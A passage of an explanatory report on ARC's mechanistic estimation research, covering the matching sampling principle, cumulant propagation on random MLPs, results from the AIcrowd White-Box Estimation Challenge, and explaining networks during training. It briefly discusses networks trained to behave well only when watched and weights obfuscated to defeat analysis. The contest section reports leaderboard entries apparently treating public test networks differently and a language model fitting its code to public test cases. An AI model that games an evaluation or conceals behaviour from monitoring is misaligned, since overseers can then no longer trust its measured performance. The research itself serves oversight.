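The bound applies to the average over contexts, not to each one. ARC thinks requiring a bound for every context would be too much, because c could itself be a program that the network runs, and π can't explain every possible program in advance. But a bound on the average allows rare large errors. If the output variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, G could be wrong by a full standard deviation in one context out of 10,000 and still satisfy the inequality.

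G also doesn't have to check that π is true. Suppose someone tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That average is extreme by chance, so π can only include an assertion that the network is an outlier, which G has to accept without checking. If explanations had to be checkable, ARC would multiply G's allowed time by the number of weights, but it doubts that this would be practical.

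### Why deduction might keep up

ARC uses the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits to argue that deduction can compete with sampling. Presuming independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Around 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference, and ARC argues that G can find it too, because something about the circuit must cause the difference.

The gates may share inputs. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the output is TRUE only when all three bits are TRUE, which happens 1/8 of the time. If an explanation includes the fact that x₂ is shared, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

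Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of their 1,024 settings. There is no reason for the number to be 502 rather than 512. The explanation only has to state that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can then test all 1,024 settings. If G can test only 512, it counts half of the remaining settings as giving 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs.

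G's advantage over sampling is smallest at that halfway point. It can shrink to a small constant factor when the remaining behaviour has no structure, so ARC conjectures only that G can match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

The principle may also apply to cleverer sampling methods than plain averaging. Someone could treat a clever sampler as the network and its random choices as the input x. The principle would then require an estimate at least as accurate as the sampler's, in the same time.

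Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure, given a record of how training or some other process selected the weights. (This is Wilson Wu of ARC, not Gabriel Wu, who wrote about deduction-projection estimators.) They call the conjecture bold, and it would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategic strengths and weaknesses.

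### What "mechanistic" means

The principle would be trivial if G did not have to be mechanistic, because sampling itself meets the conditions on time and error. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and explains it mainly through examples.

Suppose an explanation of a network suggests only that its average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic G should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest, so its estimate for the rest stays at 0. ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, a short explanation of this exists, but G can't return 1 until it gets that explanation.

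Mike Winer of ARC's rule is that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This also applies to the parts of a network. If two units rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't conclude from this that they do so in general. ARC wants this strictness because training may have produced a network that behaves well whenever someone is likely to be watching. A single unit is too simple to produce deceptive behaviour, but many units together might produce it, so Winer also looks for estimates built from simple, unrelated pieces that can't combine to mislead.

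Winer's own example uses the function that labels whole numbers +1 or −1 according to whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors. The task is to estimate the average label for numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Among the first 1,000 numbers, 493 get +1 and 507 get −1, so the labels add up to −14. Treating these numbers as a sample gives an estimate of −14/1,000, or −0.014. Winer's estimator counts every unchecked label as 0 and returns −14/2³⁰, or about −0.00000001. The labels of the first billion numbers add up to −25,216, an average of −0.000025, so counting the unchecked labels as 0 comes much closer.

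The numbers to check could also have been chosen at random, because Winer's rule forbids only the assumption that the rest are similar.

This estimator assumes that the labels average zero and that labels of different numbers are unrelated. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthens the first assumption but doesn't settle the second. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every positive δ, the size of the sum of the first N labels eventually stays below N^(1/2 + δ). The average label therefore shrinks almost as fast as the average of coin flips scored +1 or −1, which is typically about 0.00003 away from zero after 2³⁰ flips. An estimate of zero is now provably good for large enough N. But the hypothesis doesn't establish, for instance, that neighbouring numbers have matching labels half the time.

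The proof also shows, by contrast, how little a heuristic estimator needs. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code, and according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. G returns zero by default, without any explanation. When G does need an explanation, people don't have to be able to read it, because ARC intends it for an algorithm and expects that it could be as incomprehensible as the network.

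Nobody can prove or refute the matching sampling principle as it stands, because "mechanistic" has no precise definition. A theorem about a particular case can establish a method's running time and error, but whether the method counts as mechanistic remains a matter of judgement. ARC offers the rough test that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but admits that this isn't entirely correct.

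There are already borderline cases. For smooth activation functions, Wu and colleagues calculate certain averages over a bell curve by evaluating a formula at 100 chosen points and taking a weighted sum of the results. They concede that this is arguably a kind of sampling and leave the question for later. The question is minor for a smooth function of one variable but would be very important if someone did the same thing with a whole network, and ARC has no exact rule that separates the two cases.

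ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That may be true inside one small group, but an outsider who receives an estimate has no agreed test for whether it is mechanistic. Hilton has presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't be one until someone defines "mechanistic" independently.

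### Random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved under the new standard was about half-spaces. The half-space of a vector v is the set of points x for which the dot product v · x is at least 0. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that every unit of a random one-layer ReLU network is active. In the principle's notation, the vectors are the context c, and π has nothing to explain because there are no trained weights.

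Presuming independence gives a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. For two vectors at right angles, this is 1/4, which is exactly right. If the angle between them is 60°, the half-spaces overlap more, and the true probability is 1/3.

An exact description of the region where many half-spaces overlap would be far too complicated to store. ARC instead approximates the function that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, using a polynomial of limited degree:

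1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply it by the function that is 1 in the next half-space and 0 elsewhere.
3. Replace the product with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest average squared difference from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining vectors, then return the average of the final polynomial.

A small case shows how this captures the overlap. Let d = 1, and draw x from the standard bell curve in each dimension, which changes nothing because only the direction of x matters. After the first vector, the best approximation is

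1/2 + 0.399 (v₁ · x).

Multiplying this by the second half-space's function and averaging gives

1/4 + 0.159 (v₁ · v₂).

For vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60°, v₁ · v₂ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.330, and the true value is 0.333. Random vectors are usually much closer to perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, v₁ · v₂ is typically about 0.1 in size, and at 0.1 the estimate matches the true value, 0.2659, to four decimal places.

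The computing budget determines the degree. ARC uses the largest d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 samples allows d = 2, so the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients.

The hard part was speed, because fitting the polynomial by ordinary regression takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ operations per vector (100 million in this example), while sampling takes n/ε² (1 million). ARC made the method faster by writing the polynomials as sums of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated when their input follows a bell curve. This takes about 1/ε² operations per vector, apart from a logarithmic factor.

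This works when every direction is equally likely. ARC believes it can also handle some cases where one direction is more likely than the others, but it has no general solution for vectors drawn from an arbitrary multidimensional bell curve.

### Other products of random factors

A point lies in all k half-spaces when k functions, each equal to 0 or 1, multiply to 1. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, posted in May 2026, extends the method to other problems of the form

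M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x),

where c₁ to cₖ are random and F is a simple function.

One such problem is to estimate how many inputs satisfy a random logical formula. The formula consists of k clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and each clause fails on one input in eight. If we presume that clauses are independent, we estimate that a formula with two clauses holds on (7/8)² ≈ 76.6% of inputs. Suppose the second clause is "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅". The two clauses can't both fail, because the first fails only when x₁ is false and the second only when x₁ is true. The true share is therefore 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 75%. In a long formula, many pairs of clauses share variables, and the estimator has to keep track of these relations as it multiplies in one clause at a time.

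The estimator can't keep every detail of the product so far, so ARC decides what to keep based on the factors it hasn't reached yet. Call the product so far g(x) and the product of the remaining factors f(x). The final answer is the average of f(x) · g(x), so a detail of g matters only if f is likely to be correlated with it. Since the remaining factors come from a known random distribution, ARC can calculate in advance which patterns f tends to contain. It keeps the parts of g that match the strongest of these patterns and drops the others. The strength of the strongest dropped pattern limits the error. For half-spaces, the patterns worth keeping are the low-degree polynomials.

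ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and random formulas. The methods are further behind on permanents, which are sums of products of a grid's entries, when the entries are random 0s and 1s. The problem is trivial for random 1s and −1s because the products are uncorrelated, so an estimator can calculate as many as it has time for and count the rest as zero. With 0s and 1s, the products are correlated, and the problem's symmetry doesn't quite fit the theory ARC used for half-spaces and random formulas.

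### Carrying cumulants through a network

Wu and colleagues study a problem much closer to neural networks. They estimate the average of each output of an MLP over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The MLP has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and n outputs. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n.

The network's weights are drawn at random, but the estimator is given them and has to find that particular network's average outputs over its inputs. Most theory about random networks averages over the weights instead. That average would be useless here, because each weight in the final layer is as likely to be negative as positive, so an output averages zero over all possible weights.

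Covariance propagation tracks only the means and covariances in each layer, and treats the units as jointly normal, meaning that they follow a multidimensional bell curve. Wu and colleagues also track cumulants of order three and above, which are all zero for a jointly normal distribution and so measure departures from it. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for.

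The quantity |z|, where z is drawn from the standard bell curve, shows how much the extra numbers improve an estimate. Covariance propagation estimates its average after a ReLU as 0.824, while the true average is 0.798. The third-order cumulant of |z| is 0.218, which is positive because the distribution has a long tail to the right. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.802, which removes most of the error.

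The full method, cumulant propagation, first appeared in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K to track, according to the computing budget.
2. Begin with the inputs, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are all 0.
3. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step is exact for whatever cumulants it starts from.
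4. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of Hermite polynomials and use the series to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, dropping the smaller terms.
5. After the last matrix, return the means.

The approximation is accurate when the network is wide. In a network of width n, each unit sums n signals with random weights. Sums of many such signals are close to normal, so the higher-order cumulants shrink as n grows. The covariance between two units is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. The series in step 4 contains powers of this covariance, such as 1/256 and 1/4,096, so dropping the later terms adds little error.

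However, a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so dropping the later terms in this case causes an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues fix this by calculating such terms separately. For K = 2, for example, they calculate each unit's variance after the activation function exactly, under the normal approximation, and use the shortened series only for pairs of different units. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the most important cumulants of the next order. Without these two changes, the method no longer competed with sampling at large widths. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, trying to outperform sampling led to the discovery of these details, which the 2022 version lacked.

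The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. When K is 3 or more, Wu and colleagues can store the highest-order cumulants in a factorised form that takes n times less space, where n is the layer's width, and gives the same final estimate. The table shows how error and running time scale with n, ignoring constant factors and depth.

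| Highest order K | Squared error | Time, basic version | Time, factorised version | Time for sampling to reach the same error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

### What Wu and colleagues proved

According to the first of the paper's two main theorems, the basic version achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling. According to the second, if ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, the factorised version takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. The advantages in the table are larger because the theorems also cover tolerances between the rows, where the method must move up to the next K.

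Both theorems assume that the depth stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and that the activation functions are polynomials. The main experiments use ReLU networks, which the proofs don't cover because ReLU isn't a polynomial. The authors believe that more work would extend the proofs to general activation functions. The error bound is also an average over random weights, so the estimate could still be bad for an unusual network. And because a random network has no trained structure, the method uses no explanation. The theorems support the claim that deduction can compete with sampling, but they don't test whether a short explanation can give G the information it needs about a structured network.

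ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts training with random weights, so a method that follows a network through training has to begin with an estimator that works for random networks. ARC expects the step from random networks to trained ones to be much harder.

### What they measured

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4 and five random sets of weights for each configuration. The team ran about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. They divided each squared error by the variance of the network's output, so that the error from sampling with N runs is exactly 1/N. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations.

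At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4 hidden layers the factor was around 10 to 100, and in some cases the method reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. It outperformed sampling across compute budgets spanning a factor of ten million. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with GELU and tanh activations gave similar results. The advantage over sampling was even larger for rare events.

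With 8 hidden layers, the factorised versions fell behind sampling once K reached 4. The method performed even worse on narrow networks, especially deeper ones, and tracking more cumulants there sometimes increased the error. This can happen because the dropped terms are small only when the network is wide enough for its depth.

The published operation counts somewhat understate the computation the method performed. Many cumulants are duplicates, since the covariance of X and Y is also the covariance of Y and X. The team's code calculates the duplicates anyway, but the counts leave them out on the grounds that a better program would skip them. Measured by running time on a modern graphics processor, cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers but often lost to it on deeper ones. Most of that time was spent on a small fraction of the operations, which the team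 had written in slow Python code. The large published advantages are in operation counts rather than running time, though the team expects better programming to close much of the gap.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They took a random network of width 16 with 4 hidden layers and trained a network of width 8 to imitate it. Ordinary training runs both networks on random inputs to estimate how much their outputs differ. The team instead estimated this difference by covariance propagation, without running either network on any input, and adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimate. The smaller network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training for a similar amount of computation. One likely reason is that its weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Another is that sampling errors tend to cancel out over many training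 steps, while covariance propagation can be wrong in the same direction every time.

Even for random weights, the method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. The authors conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. At K = 4, doubling the number of layers L would then multiply the squared error by 16, and the width n would also have to double to bring it back down. Sampling doesn't get less accurate with depth. The authors believe some mechanistic method shares this property, but nobody has found one. Matching sampling on random MLPs whose depth grows in proportion to their width remains an open problem.

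## Did the method hold up when outsiders competed?

Cumulant propagation beat sampling on wide random networks, but its error grew with depth, and ARC's experiments stopped at 12 hidden layers. In May 2026, ARC invited outsiders to find a better method in a contest run with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic. So far, sampling has done best on deep, narrow networks, while cumulant methods have beaten plain sampling by a wide margin on wider, shallower ones.

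### The task and the rules

Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate every unit's average activation over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only the last layer counts towards the score, as the organisers confirmed in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*. Nobody can calculate the true averages exactly, so AIcrowd approximates them by running each network on about a billion random inputs.

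Contestants get far less computation than that. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) sets a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per network. One run of a Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 million operations, so the budget allows roughly 65,000 runs. The Phase 2 budget is enough for about the same number of runs of a larger network. AIcrowd counts operations instead of seconds so that faster hardware gives no advantage.

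The score for one network is

squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used),

and the lowest average score wins. A program that exceeds the budget gets the score for guessing zero everywhere. A plain sampler can't improve its score by changing the number of runs, because half as many runs double the squared error and halve the cost. Plain sampling therefore has a nearly fixed score in each phase, which makes it a convenient benchmark. In Phase 1 that score was about 647 billionths. All errors and scores below are in billionths.

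Phase 1 offered $40,000 for the best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution, and Phase 2 doubled both amounts. ARC awards the algorithmic prizes at its discretion. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it asked for mechanistic ideas and said it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code optimisation. It encouraged contestants to use language models, provided they disclosed it.

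### Phase 1: narrow and deep

Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

The details come from contestants, most of whom use pseudonyms. One of them, jamesrahenry, compiled *A technique census of Phase 1* from 53 forum topics with the help of a language model. The census covers only what people chose to publish. One contestant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than the contestant's own, and nearly all of those were undocumented.

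Many of the documented samplers did better than random sampling by choosing their inputs carefully. These networks have no added constants, so doubling an input doubles every activation. A contestant can therefore account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed, highly symmetric set of directions for every network. It scored 155, about 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

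Calculations from the weights still helped, mainly by correcting samplers. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), hyojun_kwon ran 6,000 random inputs through the network and compared their average activations at layer 6 with averages calculated from the weights. The gap shows how unrepresentative the sampled inputs are, and the program adjusts its final estimate to compensate. This cut the sampler's variance by a factor of 2.4. The correction works best at a middle layer, because activations near the input are poor predictors of the output, and the calculated averages become too inaccurate near the output.

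Entries that relied on cumulants alone did poorly. In *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, a contestant reported a score of 1,768 for a cumulant method with fitted corrections, worse than plain sampling. The same contestant's sampling entry scored 307.

The census also covers ARC's own third-order method. Its advantage shrank from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method also became unstable. The census doesn't give the baseline for these factors, but it can't be sampling with the full budget, because that was more accurate than ARC's method at depth 32. hyojun_kwon, who made these measurements, found that the method's squared error was about 290 at depth 4 and 85,000 at depth 32, and the latter is about 130 times the error of plain sampling. Figures from another group, Team Puffi, imply an error closer to 12,000 at depth 32, which is still about 18 times that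 of plain sampling.

### How errors build up with depth

Cumulant propagation makes a small approximation at every ReLU layer. hyojun_kwon found that in these networks an error in the estimated averages passes to the next layer at about full size, and each layer adds a new error. If every layer made the averages 0.1% too high, they would be about 3% too high after 32 layers. Sampling doesn't accumulate error this way because it runs each input through the real network.

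Some of the drift is very regular. One contestant found that multiplying the outputs of covariance propagation by 0.992 cut its squared error to about a third. At depth 32, this did as well as tracking third-order cumulants, with 1/500 of the computation. Three contestants arrived at almost the same constant, but nobody has derived it.

The approximation at each layer also becomes less accurate with depth. Team SOX, another Phase 1 team, found that units close to the ReLU's threshold tend to cross it together, and that this tendency grows with depth. A method that describes each unit separately can't represent this. ARC had conjectured that the squared error of its Kth-order method grows at most like the Kth power of depth. Team Puffi measured powers of 2.69 for the third-order method and 4.13 for the fourth-order one, close to the conjectured limits of 3 and 4.

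Fixing one part of the calculation at a time doesn't work well, because errors from different layers partly cancel. When a contestant called trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a tuned method with the true ones, the result got 8.5 times worse. Supplying both the true averages and the true covariances at every layer would have given a score of about 55, around fifth place on the public leaderboard. Averages and covariances are therefore enough to compete at depth 32, provided the method can keep them accurate.

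Sampling gets more accurate with depth because deep ReLU networks give nearly the same output for every input, which leaves less variation to average out. In the warm-up round, which used 8 layers of the same width, plain sampling had a squared error of about 2,700 after about 65,000 runs, compared with an error of 647 at 32 layers.

In wider networks, sampling needs more depth to catch up with propagation. An updated edition of *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compared a basic propagation method with plain sampling, giving both the same fairly small amount of computation. At width 64, sampling overtook propagation before depth 24. At width 1,024, it didn't catch up until depth 48 or later. The two were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 shape. With the full budget, sampling is much more accurate there, because its error keeps shrinking with more runs while the basic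 method's error stays the same.

### Two entries that disappeared

For a while the two leading Phase 1 entries had scores of 0.095 and 1.5, far lower than any published technique could explain. Both disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored it in August. One of the two entrants reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary score of 134. jamesrahenry described the entries as "removed, not explained", and AIcrowd does not appear to have given a public reason.

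Contestants had already noticed problems. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner reported that one submission used the same number of operations on every private test network but varying numbers on the public ones. That would make sense if the program recognised the public networks and treated them differently. It is unclear whether this submission was one of the removed entries. Another contestant disclosed a bug in the operation counter that roughly doubled the available budget, and a third found a language model fitting its program to the public test cases.

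The top entry left after the rescore scored 18.5 (lower is better), about 35 times better than plain sampling. Its author had not published the method, but jamesrahenry thinks it uses a similar amount of compute to samplers with carefully chosen directions. The best entry with a full write-up scored about 91.

### Phase 2: wide and shallow

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, a shape it said it chose to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. ARC conjectured that the squared error of the third-order method scales with the cube of that ratio. If so, the change alone would make the squared error 512 times smaller.

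The most detailed account is by a solo contestant, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, who directed the language model Claude to write all the code. As published, ARC's third-order method would have cost 3.7 times the budget at this shape. 504aldo rearranged the calculation to fit, then improved it in stages:

| Method | Squared error | Budget used | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | about 1,200 | 100% | about 1,200 |
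| ARC's covariance propagation | 3,930 | 2% (charged as 10%) | 393 |
| Third-order cumulants | 44.6 | 50% | 22.2 |
| With a shortcut for fourth-order cumulants | 22.6 | 49% | 11.1 |
| Final version, with cheaper arithmetic | 21.3 | 25% | 5.4 |

The final version scored about 220 times better than plain sampling. Plain sampling would need around 3.7 million runs to match its accuracy, while the method uses about as much compute as 17,000 runs. Even a sampler as far ahead of the benchmark as the best surviving Phase 1 entry would score only about 34.

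The method has to track relations that arise at every layer. Leaving out those from even one layer roughly quadrupled the error. But relations from earlier layers take fewer and fewer patterns to describe as they pass through the network, and storing them in compressed form reduced the computation by about a quarter. Much of the later reduction came from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which is good engineering but doesn't help anyone understand networks.

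The fourth-order shortcut is harder to assess. 504aldo found that a table of numbers that took a lot of computation was nearly proportional to the covariances the program already had, and replaced it with one fitted constant per layer. Nobody knows why this works. Another contestant looked for the same pattern in a different program and found that it weakened with depth. 504aldo replied that the two had measured different quantities, and corrected a labelling mistake in the original post. The shortcut's effect on the final error is clearer, since the error was 22.3 with the shortcut, 20.4 with the full calculation and 42.0 with neither.

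The scores are stronger evidence than the explanations because AIcrowd's grader produced them. Other entrants resubmitted 504aldo's public code, and one improved the score to 5.23 by changing a single constant in the matrix multiplication.

Sampling still had some use early in Phase 2. In *Complementary errors beat either branch*, a contestant blended covariance propagation with a small amount of sampling, 75:25, and lowered the score by about a quarter. The two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated, so they partly averaged out. 504aldo found no such benefit for the more accurate cumulant method, because the amount of sampling the compute limit allowed was far too noisy to correct it.

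504aldo was around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. The leader at the time, marius_binner, had a score of about 2.7, with lower error and less compute. 504aldo suspected that the leaders represented the relations between units differently, but didn't know. The Phase 2 evidence therefore shows that a cumulant method can beat plain sampling by a factor of more than 200 on networks of this shape, but it doesn't show that the winning method was a cumulant method.

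Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and according to a contestant's forum post, AIcrowd was due to announce the winners on 15 November. As of early December, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published final results or prize decisions for either phase. The final ranking depends on a new run on networks no contestant has seen, so the leaderboard scores are provisional. 504aldo's score seems unlikely to drop much, because the method doesn't depend on recognising particular networks.

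### Is a method that beats sampling mechanistic?

The Phase 1 samplers beat plain sampling by a wide margin, but they still got their information about each network by running it on selected inputs. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a method is mechanistic. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) make the same point about quasi-Monte Carlo in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*.

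ARC had hoped to replace the missing definition of "mechanistic" with a stricter standard of performance. As the number of runs grows, the squared error of sampling shrinks like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a series whose sum is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum of its errors is finite. AI systems could then have searched for estimators that meet this purely formal condition. ARC found several, including one for random logical formulas. But after about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which ARC verified in Lean. Hilton and colleagues now consider the main conjecture very likely false. The matching sampling principle still stands because it only requires an estimator to keep up with sampling.

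504aldo's program is a borderline case by ARC's informal standard. It runs no inputs through the network it is evaluating, but it relies on constants that 504aldo fitted on eight other networks. Using those constants means assuming that new networks will resemble those eight, and a mechanistic estimator is never supposed to rely on unseen cases resembling seen ones.

### Why the results don't carry over to trained networks

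The assumption is safe in the contest because every network comes from the same random recipe. Nobody has a comparable recipe for a trained model. A developer could fit constants on other trained models, but the new model might differ from them in a way that makes those constants wrong.

Cumulant propagation also depends on random weights, which keep the higher-order cumulants small in a wide network. Training can arrange the weights so that many signals rise and fall together. The terms the method drops may then be large, however wide the network is.

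Contestants also didn't have to find an explanation of a network or build an estimator that could use one. ARC's theorems about random networks don't require this either, but it is the part of ARC's programme that matters most for trained networks.

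## Can explanations be found for trained networks?

ARC's estimators for random networks need no explanation, but a trained network has structure that somebody has to find. The matching sampling principle states only that a suitable explanation exists. If finding it took a trillion times as long as training the network, nobody could use it. ARC therefore also has a version of the principle for explanations that can be found in a reasonable time.

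### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC calls this version "train and explain". Its training algorithm, Train, starts from a random seed s, which fixes the network's starting weights and the choice of data at each step, and outputs the trained weights. An explaining algorithm, Explain, gets the same seed and outputs an explanation. The conjecture is that each architecture has a mechanistic estimator G, and each training algorithm has an Explain that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time, such that for every tolerance ε

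E_(c,s)[(G(Train(s), Explain(s), c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_(c,s)[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

where M is the network with the weights Train(s). As before, c is the context, and G gets about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network.

Because Explain is given the seed, it can follow training step by step and add to the explanation whenever training adds structure to the weights. If it takes exactly as long as training, the developer's computing bill doubles. ARC calls this a 100% alignment tax and considers it a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. But the conjecture allows Explain to take any fixed multiple of the training time, even 1,000, which would make the method too expensive for large models.

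The inequality averages over seeds, so satisfying it means the estimates are accurate for typical training runs, but not necessarily for every run. ARC thinks G therefore doesn't need to check the explanation, since an Explain that satisfies the inequality gives accurate estimates on average, regardless of what its explanations contain.

Somebody would also have to design the version of Explain for gradient descent, because the conjecture states only that one exists for each training algorithm.

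### Why the finished weights may not be enough

It would be simpler to explain a network after training, from its weights alone. Mike Winer of ARC gives a reason from cryptography to doubt that this always works. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. More precisely, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in a feasible time which of them a scrambled version came from. For example, one program might use long multiplication and the other repeated addition. Both would still give the right products after scrambling, but nobody could feasibly tell from the scrambled code which method the original program used.

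If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC's approach is to note each new structure as training creates it, before anything can hide it. Winer thinks this monitoring is necessary for any analysis that has to withstand an adversary.

This worst-case argument implies that no efficient method can explain every possible set of weights, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training scrambles them. The researchers who explained the max-of-four network worked from its finished weights. Watching the training wouldn't always help, because if a developer started from weights that somebody else had already scrambled, a record of the later training wouldn't show what the weights computed before they were scrambled.

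### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious work on trained networks, in 2025, studied an MLP with a single, very wide hidden layer. The network computes φ(v · φ(Wx)), where x is a list of n₀ inputs drawn from the standard normal distribution, W holds the weights into the n₁ hidden units, and v holds one output weight per unit. W keeps its random starting values while gradient descent adjusts v until the network approximates some target function. ARC wants an estimator that works for any v when given a suitable explanation, and an algorithm that produces the explanation from a full record of training in time proportional to the record's length.

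ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because a trained v can make the high-order cumulants large. For example, with a suitable activation function, training could bring v · φ(Wx) close to the product x₁x₂x₃. This product has mean 0, variance 1 and third-order cumulant 0, like the standard bell curve, but its fourth-order cumulant is 24 instead of 0. A method that stopped at the third order would estimate the product's average after a final ReLU as 0.399, while the true average is 0.254.

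ARC's alternative is to write v · φ(Wx) as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a table with n₀ᵈ entries, and every cumulant can be computed from these tables. Computing the variance involves combining the tables two at a time, and computing the fourth-order cumulant involves combining them four at a time. Because the degree has no limit, there are infinitely many combinations to add up.

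ARC deals with the tables by including them in the explanation. With 10 inputs and a million hidden units, an explanation the size of v has room for about a million numbers, which is enough for tables up to roughly degree 6. According to ARC, all the tables G needs will fit as long as sampling at the same tolerance would take fewer runs than there are hidden units. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside gradient descent.

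The problem of calculating the infinite sum is only partly solved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G can add up enough terms by brute force in the time available. Otherwise it needs a fast way to calculate the terms and identify those too small to matter, and ARC was still working on this in late 2025. Nobody had yet tried the method in practice, and ARC saw reasons it might be slower or faster than sampling.

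Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, with one trained layer and bell-curve inputs. ARC does not appear to have published such a solution by early December 2026. In its main later result involving training, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger one. They used an estimator for random networks, without explaining what the small network had learned.

### Very small trained networks

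The networks in AlgZoo, which ARC published in early 2026, are transformers and recurrent networks, and each performs a simple task with an exact right answer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one number at a time and uses the same weights at every step. ARC spent by far the most time on those that report the position of the second-largest number:

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
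| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full, and about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

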